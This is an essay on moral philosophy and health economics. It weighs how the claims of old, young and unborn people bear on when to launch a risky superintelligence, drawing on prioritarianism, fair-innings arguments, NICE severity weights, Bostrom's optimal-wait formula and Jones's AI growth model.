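Prioritarians can handle risk in two ways. An "ex ante" prioritarian works out each person's expected lifetime and then applies the function, while an "ex post" prioritarian applies the function to each way a life could turn out and then takes the average. For example, a ten-year-old would normally live to 80, but a technology that can be launched only once would bring the child either 1,400 more years or immediate death. With the logarithm as the function, the launch improves the child's ex ante score as long as the chance of death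 is below 95%, the same limit as for expected years. The ex post score improves only if the chance is below 58%, because dying at ten scores so badly that even a small chance of it weighs heavily. Both methods favour the young over the old in Bognar's example, but they can disagree about whether to gamble at all.

Adler and colleagues also show that the value of a statistical life lacks this built-in preference for the young, since a younger person may have less money to spend. They add that the single figure US agencies use for all ages conflicts with both prioritarianism and simply adding up people's well-being, because under each the benefit of reducing a risk varies with age.

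### The life-years answer to the delay case

Someone who counts years needs two more numbers than someone who counts lives. Let *G* be the average number of years lost by each person who dies during the year of waiting, and *L* the average number each living person would lose in a disaster. Waiting costs 62 million × *G* years, and lowering the risk by *d* saves 8.2 billion × *L* × *d*. The two are equal when

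*d* = 0.76 percentage points × *G* ÷ *L*

Suppose the technology would add ten years to everybody's life, so *G* is 10. The average person alive has about 40 ordinary years left and would lose the extra ten as well, so *L* is about 50. The threshold drops to about 0.15 points. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9.5% was not worth a year's wait when counting lives, but the wait saves about 2 billion years of life and loses 620 million, so by that count waiting is clearly better.

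Ten years is probably too low if the people saved would live a normal lifespan. The 3.4 million babies who die in a year would each gain about 70 years, which alone adds nearly four years to the average over all 62 million deaths. With *G* at 20 and *L* still at 50, the threshold is 0.30. McMahan would count a baby's loss as much less than 70 years, which would lower the average.

The threshold rises as the technology gets better. If it added 100 years to everyone's life, *G* would be 100 and *L* about 140, and the threshold would be 0.54. If everyone who survived the launch could expect 1,400 more years whatever their age, as Bostrom supposes, an 80-year-old who died just before it would lose as much as a child who died then, so *G* and *L* would be equal and the threshold would be back at 0.76. In that case the loss argument gives no reason to favour the young. Followers of McMahan might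 even favour the old slightly over small children, whose links to their later selves are weaker.

The fairness argument survives this change. An 80-year-old who dies before the launch has at least had 80 years, and a child who dies in a disaster has had ten. Take a typical person who dies during the year of waiting to be 70 and a typical living person to be 30. The thresholds, in percentage points, are then roughly:

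| Assumption | Counting lives | Counting years | Square root | Logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The saved gain 10 years, disaster costs 50 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Everyone would live another 1,400 years | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

So the view that the young should come first supports a good deal of extra caution if the technology is an ordinary medical advance, but only a little if it would end ageing. A fifty-year difference in age matters less when both people could live for fourteen centuries. Even the logarithm, which made the 20-year-old count three times as much as the 70-year-old in Bognar's example, lowers the threshold in the second case by only about a fifth.

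A fixed age cutoff such as Harris's gives a different answer. Suppose that half of the 62 million, and about half a billion living people, have already had their seventy years, and that their deaths don't count. The threshold becomes 31 million ÷ 7.7 billion, or about 0.40 points, however long people would live after the launch. Ignoring these deaths is stricter than anything Harris proposed, since Harris would apply the cutoff only when not everyone could be saved.

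### Infants and adolescents

Taken alone, the fairness argument puts babies first, because they have had the least life. Persad and colleagues reject this conclusion. They think the death of a 20-year-old woman is worse than that of a two-month-old girl, and that most people agree. They argue that an adolescent has received years of education and parental care, which would be wasted, and has a developed personality with plans that only a complete life can fulfil.

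These reasons fit poorly with the rest of the argument. If the old should give way because they have had more, it is odd that an adolescent should come before a baby for having had more care and education. Other critics have accused the system of discriminating unfairly against children. Rich teenagers have usually received more than poor ones, but Persad and colleagues give both the same claim, because they count the upbringing that a person of that age was entitled to, whatever that person actually got.

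Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) point out in *Standing By Our Principles*, a reply to two of their critics, that those critics also favour adolescents over infants, but on a different basis. McMahan's account seems a better basis than wasted investment. On that account, a baby has a smaller claim because it has less to lose in the sense that matters, and the fairness argument applies only among people who already have a strong interest in living. The fairness argument therefore cannot produce the curve of the complete lives system without the loss argument.

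### Groups that live longer

Women live longer than men on average, and the rich live longer than the poor. If the reason to save people is the years they have left, then saving a rich 40-year-old is worth more than saving a poor one, and groups that already tend to die younger get lower priority. This may be the most damaging objection to counting years. Adler and colleagues confirm that in their model, when we simply add up well-being, the value of saving someone rises with that person's chances of surviving later years.

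One reply is to use the same life expectancy for everybody. The Global Burden of Disease studies now do this, after originally using 80 years for men and 82.5 for women. This removes the unfairness, but the result no longer measures what each person would really lose.

Prioritarians can instead give extra weight to the shorter-lived person, but whether this is enough to favour that person depends on the method. If one 40-year-old is likely to live to 85 and another to 75, an ex post prioritarian still favours the first, because both have already had forty years and the first has more to come. An ex ante prioritarian gives more weight to the person with the lower expected lifespan. With the logarithm, each person's weight is one divided by their expected lifespan. Multiplying this by the years they have left gives scores of 45 ÷ 85 = 0.53 and 35 ÷ 75 = 0.47, so the first person still comes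 out ahead. With the steeper function the two are almost level, and with anything steeper than that the second comes out ahead.

Adler and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied their model to Americans at five levels of income, allowing for the longer lives of the rich. With the logarithm, income made almost no difference to priority, and with the steeper function the poor came first at every age. By contrast, the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people would pay to reduce their risk of death, was generally more than 20 times as high for someone near the top of the income scale as for someone near the bottom.

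Prioritarians also count past hardship, because they assess a person's whole life. A poor 70-year-old may therefore have a stronger claim than a rich 60-year-old with the same number of years to gain. People who add up only future years would treat the two claims as equal.

Differences between countries are harder to deal with. Persad and colleagues let each society decide what a complete life is, and ask only that its members accept that people who have not had one have a stronger claim. This works for donor hearts, which a country shares out among its own patients, but the delay case involves one launch for the whole world. If a complete life were 60 years in a poorer country and 80 in a richer one, a 65-year-old would count as having had enough in the first but not in the second. A single standard for the whole world avoids this.

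### Whether a fair innings grows when lifespans do

A life of seventy years, once considered long, is now fairly short in rich countries. In *‘Fair innings’ in the face of ageing and demographic change*, Hazra, Gulliford and Rudisill (2018) revisit Williams's argument at a time when 125 million people were aged 80 or over and the United Nations expected that number to triple by 2050. They question whether longer lives place an unfair burden on younger generations.

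If the norm stays at seventy, more and more people will live on what Williams called borrowed time, and a society could deny treatment to people who have decades of healthy life ahead. If the norm rises with average lifespans, medical progress creates new claims, because a person of 75 who had a fair innings by the old standard can fall short of the new one.

The philosopher Daniel Callahan has long argued for age limits on life-extending care. Some people think that human nature sets the length of a complete life, and that everyone should therefore accept that limit even when treatments are plentiful. Persad and colleagues do not make this claim, and leave each society to decide how long a complete life is.

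If the norm for a fair innings rises when a technology ends ageing, the old and the young have almost equal claims. With a norm of 1,400 years, an 80-year-old would be 1,320 years short and a ten-year-old 1,390 years short. On Williams's approach their claims would differ by about 5%, and the threshold in the delay case would return to nearly 0.76 points. If the norm stays at seventy, the 80-year-old has no claim to weigh against the child's.

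One solution is to set each birth cohort's norm at the lifespan it could expect while growing up. The 80-year-old has then had a fair innings, and the child, who may grow up expecting centuries, has not. But this bases the child's stronger claim on an expectation that the launch itself would create. If society never launches, the child loses nothing it was entitled to. Lifetime prioritarians avoid the problem because they need no norm. They compare only how much life each person ends up with, so the ten-year-old who dies has still done worse than the 80-year-old, by seventy years.

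## The view that those with least time left have the stronger claim

A defender of the old can compare how people are doing now instead of how their whole lives will have gone. On that comparison the old are often worse off, since they are more likely to be ill or in pain and are much closer to death. Lifetime prioritarians put the ten-year-old ahead of the 80-year-old because the 80-year-old has already had seventy more years, but those past years do nothing for somebody who is ill today. The old are also least able to wait. In the delay case, a ten-year-old is almost certain to be alive for a launch next year, but about one in 22 Americans aged 80 would die first.

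### Badly off now, or over a whole life

The philosopher McKerlie points out in *Justice and the Elderly* that most theories of justice compare whole lives. A lasting age limit on dialysis, like the one Daniels discusses, makes nobody's whole life worse than anyone else's, so it is not unfair under a theory that compares only whole lives.

In *Justice Between the Young and the Old*, McKerlie tests this idea with an imaginary city where the old live in miserable retirement homes and the young live in lovely apartments. Everyone starts in the apartments and ends in the homes, so their lives are equal overall. Many people still think the city treats its old residents unjustly.

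Daniels's approach, which asks how a prudent person would spread resources over one life, may not help these residents much. McKerlie argues that a prudent planner would put most of the resources into youth and middle age, because improving the life of someone very old and very ill is hard and expensive, and because the planner may die before using money saved for extreme old age. McKerlie's deeper objection is that prudence within one life aims at the largest total benefit, while fairness between people does not.

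McKerlie's alternative is to give priority to people who are badly off at their present stage of life. Suppose a young person's life now scores 8 out of ten and an old person's scores 2 (the numbers are invented). The same money could raise the young person to 10 or the old person to 3. The prudent planner would choose the larger gain, but on McKerlie's view the smaller one may matter more. McKerlie does not think this priority always wins, because reasons to do with whole lives also count and are often stronger.

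One difficulty for the view is that nobody can say how long a stage of life is. *Justice Between the Young and the Old*, a review of McKerlie's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses this problem, which McKerlie admits. Suppose half of a group is poor from 65 to 75 and rich from 75 to 85, while the other half is rich first and then poor. The two halves are unequal if each decade counts as a stage, but equal if the stage is the full twenty years.

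The reviewer also objects that the priority has nothing to do with age as such. A miserable 25-year-old has the same claim as a miserable 75-year-old, and a rich and happy 80-year-old has no special claim. McKerlie accepts this. Ignoring age may even be an advantage when the technology is risky, since a 30-year-old with terminal cancer needs an early launch as much as most 80-year-olds do.

McKerlie also shows that making the young and old more equal at one moment can make their whole lives less equal. If today's young pay to help today's old, who never paid for anybody, the young do worse over their lives. The reviewer replies that the conflict disappears if each generation pays in turn. This works for pensions, but a launch that might kill everyone happens once, so the young who bear the extra risk cannot pass that burden on.

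### Urgency and nearness to death

Doctors often feel that they should treat the patient in the worst condition first, even if someone else would benefit more. McKerlie reports that the philosopher Frances Kamm has defended this priority, which she calls "urgency", in particular detail. It often favours the old, whose illnesses tend to be more severe, while a rule of doing the most good often favours somebody younger. But Kamm's work supports the old only in part, because she uses "need" to mean how little life a person will have had if nobody helps them, and in that sense the young are needier.

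Being near death may itself strengthen a claim. On the deprivation account, death is bad because of the good life it takes away, so briefly delaying an old person's death can matter less than curing a younger person's painful but otherwise harmless disease, which some people find disturbing. Kamm thinks death is bad for reasons beyond the loss of welfare. If so, preventing a death might deserve some priority over preventing an illness. McKerlie adds that the delay would have to be substantial and the extra life of acceptable quality. A few more weeks in intensive care might fail both conditions, but a technology that ended ageing would easily meet them.

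But this argument doesn't separate the old from the young in the delay case, because a failed launch would kill the child too. The old need the further argument that they will get no later chance. Persad and colleagues rejected "sickest first" for donor hearts partly because patients who are less sick now will be just as sick next year. Hearts will still be scarce then, so a patient who gives way today may lose out again. By contrast, a successful launch next year would save everybody still alive, so a healthy person who gives way to an urgent one loses only some safety.

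Whether waiting is in a person's interest depends on their chance of dying during the wait. If waiting a year lowers the risk of disaster from 10% to 9%, anyone with more than a 1.1% chance of dying within that year is more likely to survive if the technology is launched now. That group includes most very old people and some sick people of every age.

### Bostrom's case for launching sooner

Bostrom argues that the best date to launch superintelligence is earlier if the interests of the worse off get extra weight, as prioritarianism holds, than if the interests of all existing people count equally. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable lose less if the launch fails and gain more if it succeeds. The old and the sick also have less time to wait for better odds.

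Bostrom argues that priority for the poor also favours speed because, although poor countries have younger populations, the average person there has fewer years left than the average person in a rich country. For a short delay, however, the relevant comparison may be the chance of dying during it, which by INED's figures is about a third lower in Africa than in Europe, where far more people are old.

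Bostrom's conclusion also depends on how length of life affects who counts as badly off. Bostrom considers four measures.

| Measure | Who counts as badly off | Effect on the launch date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years left | People who will die soon | Earlier |
| Years already had | The young | Later |
| Total years | People whose whole lives will be short | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
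| Full cup | People who may die before about seventy | Much later |

The years-left measure fits this view most directly. Being about to sicken and die seems a misfortune, so this measure gives the old extra weight, and they are the people who want an early launch.

Bostrom uses an example to reject measuring the strength of people's claims by how many years they have already lived. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease, which will kill each of them at 30. There is one dose of a therapy that would let the recipient live to 50. Bostrom thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because they have lived fewer years. Their claims seem equal, or perhaps the 20-year-old's is stronger, since that patient will die sooner.

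The example is convincing, but the young lose very little in it. Both patients would die at the same age without the therapy, so their lives would be equally short. In Bognar's example, patients aged 20 and 70 will both die now without the drug, so their lives would be very unequal in length. The total-years measure, which Bostrom finds more plausible, puts the 20-year-old first. Lifetime prioritarians, at least, have always based the fairness argument for the young on total years.

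### Whose whole life will be shorter?

The total-years measure favours an early launch only if the old can expect shorter lives overall than the young. At American death rates for 2024, an 80-year-old can expect to die at 89.4 and a ten-year-old at 79.5, because the 80-year-old has already survived the years in which many others die. But Bostrom argues that the young will benefit from many more decades of medical progress. If lifespans in rich countries keep rising as they have recently, he suggests, people aged around 80 would have the shortest lives overall.

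Official projections of medical progress suggest a smaller difference. *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) compares life expectancy in England with and without expected improvements in death rates. The improvements add about 9 years for a boy born in 2020, 5.5 for a man of 30 and 2.2 for a man of 60. Adding 9 years to the American ten-year-old's total lifespan gives 88.5, still slightly below the 80-year-old's. This is a rough comparison between two countries, but it suggests the total lifespans of the old and the young are too close to give much reason to hurry.

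The case for favouring the old would be much stronger if a separate breakthrough in life extension were coming in, say, twenty years. People who died before it would have far shorter lives than people who lived to see it, so the total-years measure would give the old much more weight. But Bostrom also notes that if ageing were about to slow down anyway, most people could reasonably wait longer for a safer superintelligence.

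Sá Valente (2023), in *Longevity and Age-Group Justice*, argues more generally that a theory of fairness between young and old must also deal with fairness between people who live longer and people who die sooner. This matters for Bostrom's argument because the two can conflict. An 80-year-old has few years left but has already outlived many people, while a ten-year-old who dies in a failed launch has had a much shorter life than most people.

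Bostrom weights each person by how they would fare without superintelligence. An ex post prioritarian instead gives the most weight to the worst outcomes, such as a child killed at ten, and so favours waiting. In the 1,400-year version of the delay case, the logarithm lowered the threshold from 0.76 to about 0.60 percentage points. So only some versions of prioritarianism favour an earlier launch.

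The threshold rises in the versions that favour the old. Suppose everyone would gain equally from a successful launch, but the claims of the people who would die during the year of waiting count twice as much, on average, as those of the population as a whole. The threshold then doubles to about 1.5 percentage points. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9% would no longer justify a year's delay, though it did when every life counted the same. The theory does not require a weight of two, so the size of the shift is a matter of judgement.

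### The full cup

The full-cup measure treats a human life as a cup that is full at about seventy years. On this view, dying before then is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. The measure concerns how much good further years would do someone, whereas a fair innings concerns what people are entitled to compared with others, and may grow longer as lifespans do.

If years of life after seventy had little value, there would be more reason to delay the launch. Success would be worth less, since much of its value lies in very long lives. The young would count as worse off, because they might die before seventy, and they would also have more to lose from a failed launch. People over seventy would have little at stake, so their interest in speed would count for little.

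Bostrom thinks the idea that a year is worth less to an old person confuses old age with the things that usually come with it, such as illness, pain, loneliness and the loss of independence. Years in that condition may well be worth less. But a technology that restored youthful health and also kept friends and family alive would remove most of these troubles, and then it is hard to see why a year should lose its value because the person was born more than seventy years ago.

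This is a strong reply to the claim that life after seventy is worth little, but it doesn't answer the claim about fairness. Someone can agree that a 75-year-old would enjoy another century as much as anyone and still think that a ten-year-old should come first, because the ten-year-old has not yet had a normal life.

Bostrom adds that old people often value further life highly, citing a 1998 study by Joel Tsevat and colleagues. The researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up one month at most. The patients would give up less time than their surrogate decision-makers expected. The surviving patients would give up even less when asked again a year later.

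The study is good evidence against assuming that very old patients don't much want to live, and it should worry relatives and doctors who think they can guess what these patients want. It is weaker evidence against the idea of the full cup, because the patients compared different kinds of year at 80 or older, not a year at 85 with a year at 25. The question was also hypothetical, patients who were too ill or confused to answer could not take part, and those who survived the year may have been the healthier ones. The researchers didn't ask about a gamble either, and someone who won't give up two months of life for excellent health may also be unwilling to risk immediate death for a longer life.

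### How England weighs severe illness

Health services face a similar choice when they decide how much to spend on people who are dying. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new treatments the public health service should fund. Under its current limits, NICE can normally approve a treatment that costs up to £25,000 to £35,000 for each QALY gained. It counts the QALYs for more when the patients are severely ill, and it measures severity in two ways:

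absolute shortfall = QALYs expected without the illness − QALYs expected with it

proportional shortfall = absolute shortfall ÷ QALYs expected without the illness

Wailoo states that both measures ignore past health, so a patient's weight does not depend on whether they have been ill since childhood or have had eighty good years. The calculation compares patients under existing NHS care with people of the same age and sex in the general population, and discounts future years at 3.5%.

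NICE multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 if the absolute shortfall is at least 12 QALYs or the proportional shortfall is at least 0.85. It multiplies them by 1.7 if the absolute shortfall is at least 18 or the proportional shortfall is at least 0.95. If the two measures give different weights, the higher one applies.

To illustrate with round numbers, suppose that a 30-year-old without the illness would live 50 more years at 85% of full health, and an 80-year-old nine more years at 75%. After discounting, that is about 20.6 QALYs for the 30-year-old and 5.9 for the 80-year-old. For real assessments, researchers have calculated averages by age and sex, such as those McNamara, Schneider and colleagues give in *Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy Norms for the English Population*.

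| Effect of the illness | 30-year-old: absolute | 30-year-old: proportional | Weight | 80-year-old: absolute | 80-year-old: proportional | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate death | 20.6 | 1.00 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| Half a QALY left | 20.1 | 0.98 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| One QALY left | 19.6 | 0.95 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Loss of 60% of future QALYs | 12.4 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 0.60 | 1 |

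The absolute shortfall favours the young, who have more to lose. The proportional shortfall treats two people alike if each is about to lose everything they have left, so it is more favourable to the old. An 80-year-old cannot reach an absolute shortfall of 12 QALYs, because even a healthy person of that age expects only about half that many. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, put the age above which a shortfall of 12 is impossible at about 62. That age is slightly higher under the new quality-of-life values that NICE adopted in August 2026.

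NICE reports that the proportional shortfall determines the weight in most decisions. But even the highest weight doesn't put the old first. In the example, if both patients would otherwise die at once, a cure gives the 80-year-old 5.9 QALYs, which count as 10, and the 30-year-old 20.6, which count as 35. At £35,000 per QALY, NICE could pay up to about £350,000 for the 80-year-old's cure and £1.2 million for the 30-year-old's.

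### The end-of-life rule that NICE replaced

From about 2009 to 2022, NICE had a rule much closer to the view that those with least time left have the stronger claim. It gave a weight of about 1.7 to treatments that would add at least three months to the lives of patients who could expect to live less than two years. A 40-year-old and an 80-year-old qualified on the same terms, however many years of life they would lose to the disease.

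Wailoo and colleagues examined 464 decisions from the period before the change. The end-of-life rule had covered 81 of them, and the patients in those decisions were 59 years old on average. Only one of the 81 was for a group with an average age below 37, and it concerned a drug for babies and young children with spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Under the present weights, 16 of the 81 would still get 1.7, 58 would get 1.2, and 7 would get no extra weight, for an average of 1.28. About a quarter of the decisions that the old rule had not covered would now get some extra weight.

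NICE chose the new cut-offs so that the average weight, and therefore roughly the total cost, would stay the same. Wailoo and colleagues found that the average weight hardly changed. It was 1.125 in 91 decisions under the new system and 1.116 in the earlier ones. These figures leave out more than a third of the earlier decisions, often because the researchers could not find how many QALYs the patients would expect under existing care. Since the average stayed about the same, extra weight for one group meant less for another. Some priority moved from people near death to people with severe long-term illness, including children. In all the earlier decisions with an absolute shortfall of more than 18 QALYs, the patients' average age was under 20.

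NICE made the change to give extra weight to a wider range of conditions, not to lower the priority of older people. It based the cut-offs on a budget constraint rather than a theory of fairness. The weights may change again. According to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026), a large study of public preferences began its main phase in January 2026 and should report by the end of 2027.

### Whether the old have already had their share

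A young person can object that an 80-year-old has already had the chance to grow up, work, fall in love and raise a family. A ten-year-old who dies in a failed launch will have had almost none of these chances, and it seems wrong to risk the child's life for the 80-year-old's sake.

McKerlie replies that past happiness does not relieve present misery. If an old woman is in pain, it is no comfort that she was happy at thirty, and the residents of the unequal city still live in miserable homes. This seems right for pain relief, pensions and decent care, but less persuasive for extending life. Priority for bad stages of life gives the old a strong claim to be free of illness. But once a technology had made them young and healthy, their further years would be good ones and would have no more priority than a child's.

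Defenders of the old can also say that the young now hope for much more life than the old have had. If a successful launch would give everyone centuries of life, the 80-year-old and the child have both had only a small part of that. This reply works only for a technology that ends ageing. If the technology would add ten years to a normal life, the 80-year-old has already had most of what the child hopes for, and the young person's objection is as strong as before.

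The objection is also stronger against launching at all than against launching this year instead of next. Compared with never launching, a launch puts at risk about seventy ordinary years of the child's life and only nine of the 80-year-old's. But if the launch will happen this year or next, the child faces a risk either way, and the old are asking the child to accept a 10% risk instead of 9%.

On those figures, waiting lowers the 80-year-old's chance of surviving by about 3.2 percentage points and raises the child's by one. The 80-year-old therefore has a stronger claim than any single child. If everyone's chances count equally and can be added together, four children outweigh one 80-year-old, and there are many more people in the child's position. Someone who thinks we should satisfy the strongest individual claim, however many weaker claims oppose it, would launch now. But that principle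 has a serious drawback, because it would also favour launching now if only one 80-year-old stood to lose by waiting and billions of young people stood to gain.

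## The view that people alive now come before people who may never be born

The views so far concern how to divide gains and losses among people who already exist, and their answers to the delay case all left out the unborn. A launch that might kill everyone could also prevent future people from being born. On a person-affecting view, that second effect has no weight of its own, which is a reason to leave the unborn out.

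### Why the living might come first

The simplest reason for this view is that a death harms the person who dies. If delaying the technology by a year leads to 62 million deaths, each of those people loses something. If humanity ends, 8.2 billion people lose their lives. People who hold this view count all of those deaths, but they don't add the people who would have been born later, because they think that absence is not a loss for anyone.

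Another argument for this view came from a commenter in the online discussion of Bostrom's timing paper, who wanted to give the living even more priority than the paper does. The commenter argued that counting possible people leaves actual people with almost no weight. Suppose 10^23 people might live in the future. Even if each counted for a billionth of a living person, together they would outweigh everyone alive by more than 10,000 to one. The commenter called this a "ghastly moral stance" and rejected it whatever the risks of AI turn out to be.

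The same commenter held that rules slowing AI would harm the people whom a cure would have saved. Others replied that missing a benefit differs from suffering a harm, since a cancer patient cannot sue a scientist who retired a year before they would have found the cure. The commenter answered that someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head harms the patient. But a rule that delays a dangerous technology differs from the gunman because it also protects the same patients from being killed by that technology. Whether the delay harms them depends mostly on whether it improves their odds of survival.

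The commenter admitted that the case for speed rests largely on the risk being low. The arithmetic argument also applies to fewer people than it seems to, because it works only against those who give every possible person a fixed weight, however many there might be. Someone can instead care about humanity's survival to a limited extent, much as a person can give only a tenth of their income to a cause.

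### Launch now or never

In his paper, Bostrom works out in detail what priority for the living implies. He argues against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that calls for a global ban on advanced AI. He replies that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too, over the next few decades. Other writers had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which suggests a healthy player with little to win. Bostrom compares it to heart surgery on a patient who already has a fatal illness. The patient has to consider how much risk to tolerate, whether a better surgeon may turn up later, and how good life would be after the operation. Bostrom's model includes a counterpart to each of these considerations.

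The first version allows only two choices, launching today or never. Without superintelligence, the average living person has about 40 years left. With it, by Bostrom's estimate, they would have about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The two sides are equal when 1 − *x* is 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 0.029, so launching is better whenever *x* is below about 97%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. If success only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

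Bostrom told critics that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading, because the rule only identifies when life expectancy goes up. It also ignores the option of launching later, which matters far more in practice. Few people who worry about AI want to do without it forever, and Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually.

### How long to wait

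Suppose instead that safety work lowers the risk year by year. Bostrom then asks which launch date gives living people the most expected years of life, and finds

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

The symbols mean the following:

- *t*\* is the best number of years to wait.
- *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the speed at which safety work shrinks that chance. If the chance falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so a 10% yearly fall gives *r* ≈ 0.105.
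- *m*₀ is the mortality hazard before the launch. Bostrom uses 1/40, or 0.025.
- *m*₁ is the hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.0007.
- ln is the natural logarithm. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

The formula balances two rates. Let *p* be the chance of disaster at some moment. Waiting a little longer improves a person's odds at the launch at the rate *r* × *p*. It also exposes them to the hazard *m*₀, though dying during the wait costs them the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which has a chance of 1 − *p*. There is a small correction of *m*₁, because the time spent waiting is itself time alive. The gain and the cost are equal when

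*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, this comes to about 19%. So if the risk starts at 50%, people should wait 9.4 years for it to drop to that level. If it starts at 10%, they should launch immediately. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now |
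| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best only when the risk is high and safety work makes moderate progress. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the job is soon done. (Anyone using the paper's own table should know that it contains a misprint, which a reader found. For a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, it gives 14.3 years, and the formula gives about 31.4.)

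### The formula at three ages

Bostrom applies the formula to an average person and says only in general terms that the old should want an earlier launch. The next table, which is not from the paper, applies the formula to people with 9, 40 and 70 years left to live, assuming a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year. The last column returns to the choice between launching now and never launching, and assumes that success adds only 20 years of life.

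| Years left | Best wait | Risk at launch | Highest risk worth taking for 20 more years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | None | 50% | 69% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% | 33% |
| 70 | 14 years | 11% | 22% |

Someone with nine years left to live, about what an 80-year-old American can expect, should accept a 50% chance of death today. Someone with 70 years left should wait until the chance falls to about 11%.

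These waits depend heavily on the assumption of a constant hazard, and using real hazards changes the result for everyone. A constant hazard of 1/9 per year implies a 10.5% chance of dying within a year, but an actual 80-year-old has a 4.6% chance. Launching now gives that person a 50% chance of survival, while waiting a year gives 95.4% × 55%, or 52.5%, so they should wait at least a year. If the death rate climbs steadily from 4.6% at 80 to 13.8% at 90, the best wait is about three years.

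The young should wait much longer than the table suggests. A ten-year-old who waits 14 years is 24 at the launch. Healthy people of about that age in rich countries already have the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. They would lose almost nothing by waiting longer, so a purely self-interested 24-year-old would keep waiting until their death rate began to rise.

A hazard of 1/40 means that 2.5% of all living people, about 200 million, die in the first year. The true figure is 0.76%, or 62 million. The model gets the average length of life about right but puts far too many of the deaths early, which makes waiting look worse than it is. Using 0.76% in the formula raises the best wait from 9.4 years to about 20 when the starting risk is 50%. The best wait would be somewhat shorter because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

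The difference reverses the answer in the case where a one-year delay cuts the risk from 10% to 9%. With a hazard of 1/40, the average person has a 90% chance of surviving if the launch happens now and an 88.8% chance if it happens in a year, so launching now is better. At the actual death rate, waiting gives 90.3% and is slightly better. Someone who cares only about the living can therefore accept everything in Bostrom's argument except the constant hazard and still prefer to wait.

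### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds further assumptions one at a time. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the results are:

| Assumption | Best wait |
| --- | --- |
| Every future year counts the same | 9.4 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of distance | 11.3 years |
| The same discount, and life is twice as good after success | 6.7 years |
| The same discount, and life is ten times as good | 4.1 years |
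| The same discount, life twice as good, and some dislike of risk | 8.4 years |

Discounting favours waiting here because most of the benefit lies centuries away, while a death at the launch would come soon. The better life after the launch would be, the stronger the case for launching sooner, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and a 10% yearly fall in risk, waiting is still best whenever the risk is above about 34%, even if life after the launch were infinitely good. Someone who expects a wonderful future also has more reason to want to survive to see it, and a year of safety work may raise their chance of doing so.

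A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the best wait, depending on how much better life becomes. If life gets longer but no better, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life also becomes twice as good, the same change shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because a more impatient person is less willing to put off the better life.

Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. To allow for this, Bostrom draws on surveys in health economics and makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, so each added year counts for less than the one before. This is only mild caution, since someone with these preferences would take the toss if heads multiplied their remaining life by a little over two and a half. Many people would surely still refuse, which is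 a reason to treat the 8.4 years as low.

Safety work may also progress unevenly. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can study the dangerous system itself and use it to help with the work, followed by diminishing returns. In this version, the best plan is often to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it.

A further version adds safety tests that a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures, rather than set a date in advance. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

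Bostrom says that none of this implies a particular policy, since nobody controls the date and an attempted pause could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later pauses, push the work into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, whichever view of the old, the young and the unborn is right.

### Wealth matters less than survival

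In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2024) asks when a society should keep developing AI and when it should stop. The working paper behind the article, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), describes an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. A planner adopts the AI if the population's expected well-being, allowing for that risk, is higher with it than without it.

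The extinction risk that the planner accepts depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people, which Jones measures with a number called γ. If γ is close to 1, getting richer stays worthwhile for a long time, and the planner accepts up to a 35% chance of extinction. If γ is 2 or 3, as many economists assume, there is a limit to how much good money can do, and the planner accepts at most 4.9% or 1.9%, respectively. Even immediate, infinite wealth would raise these figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%.

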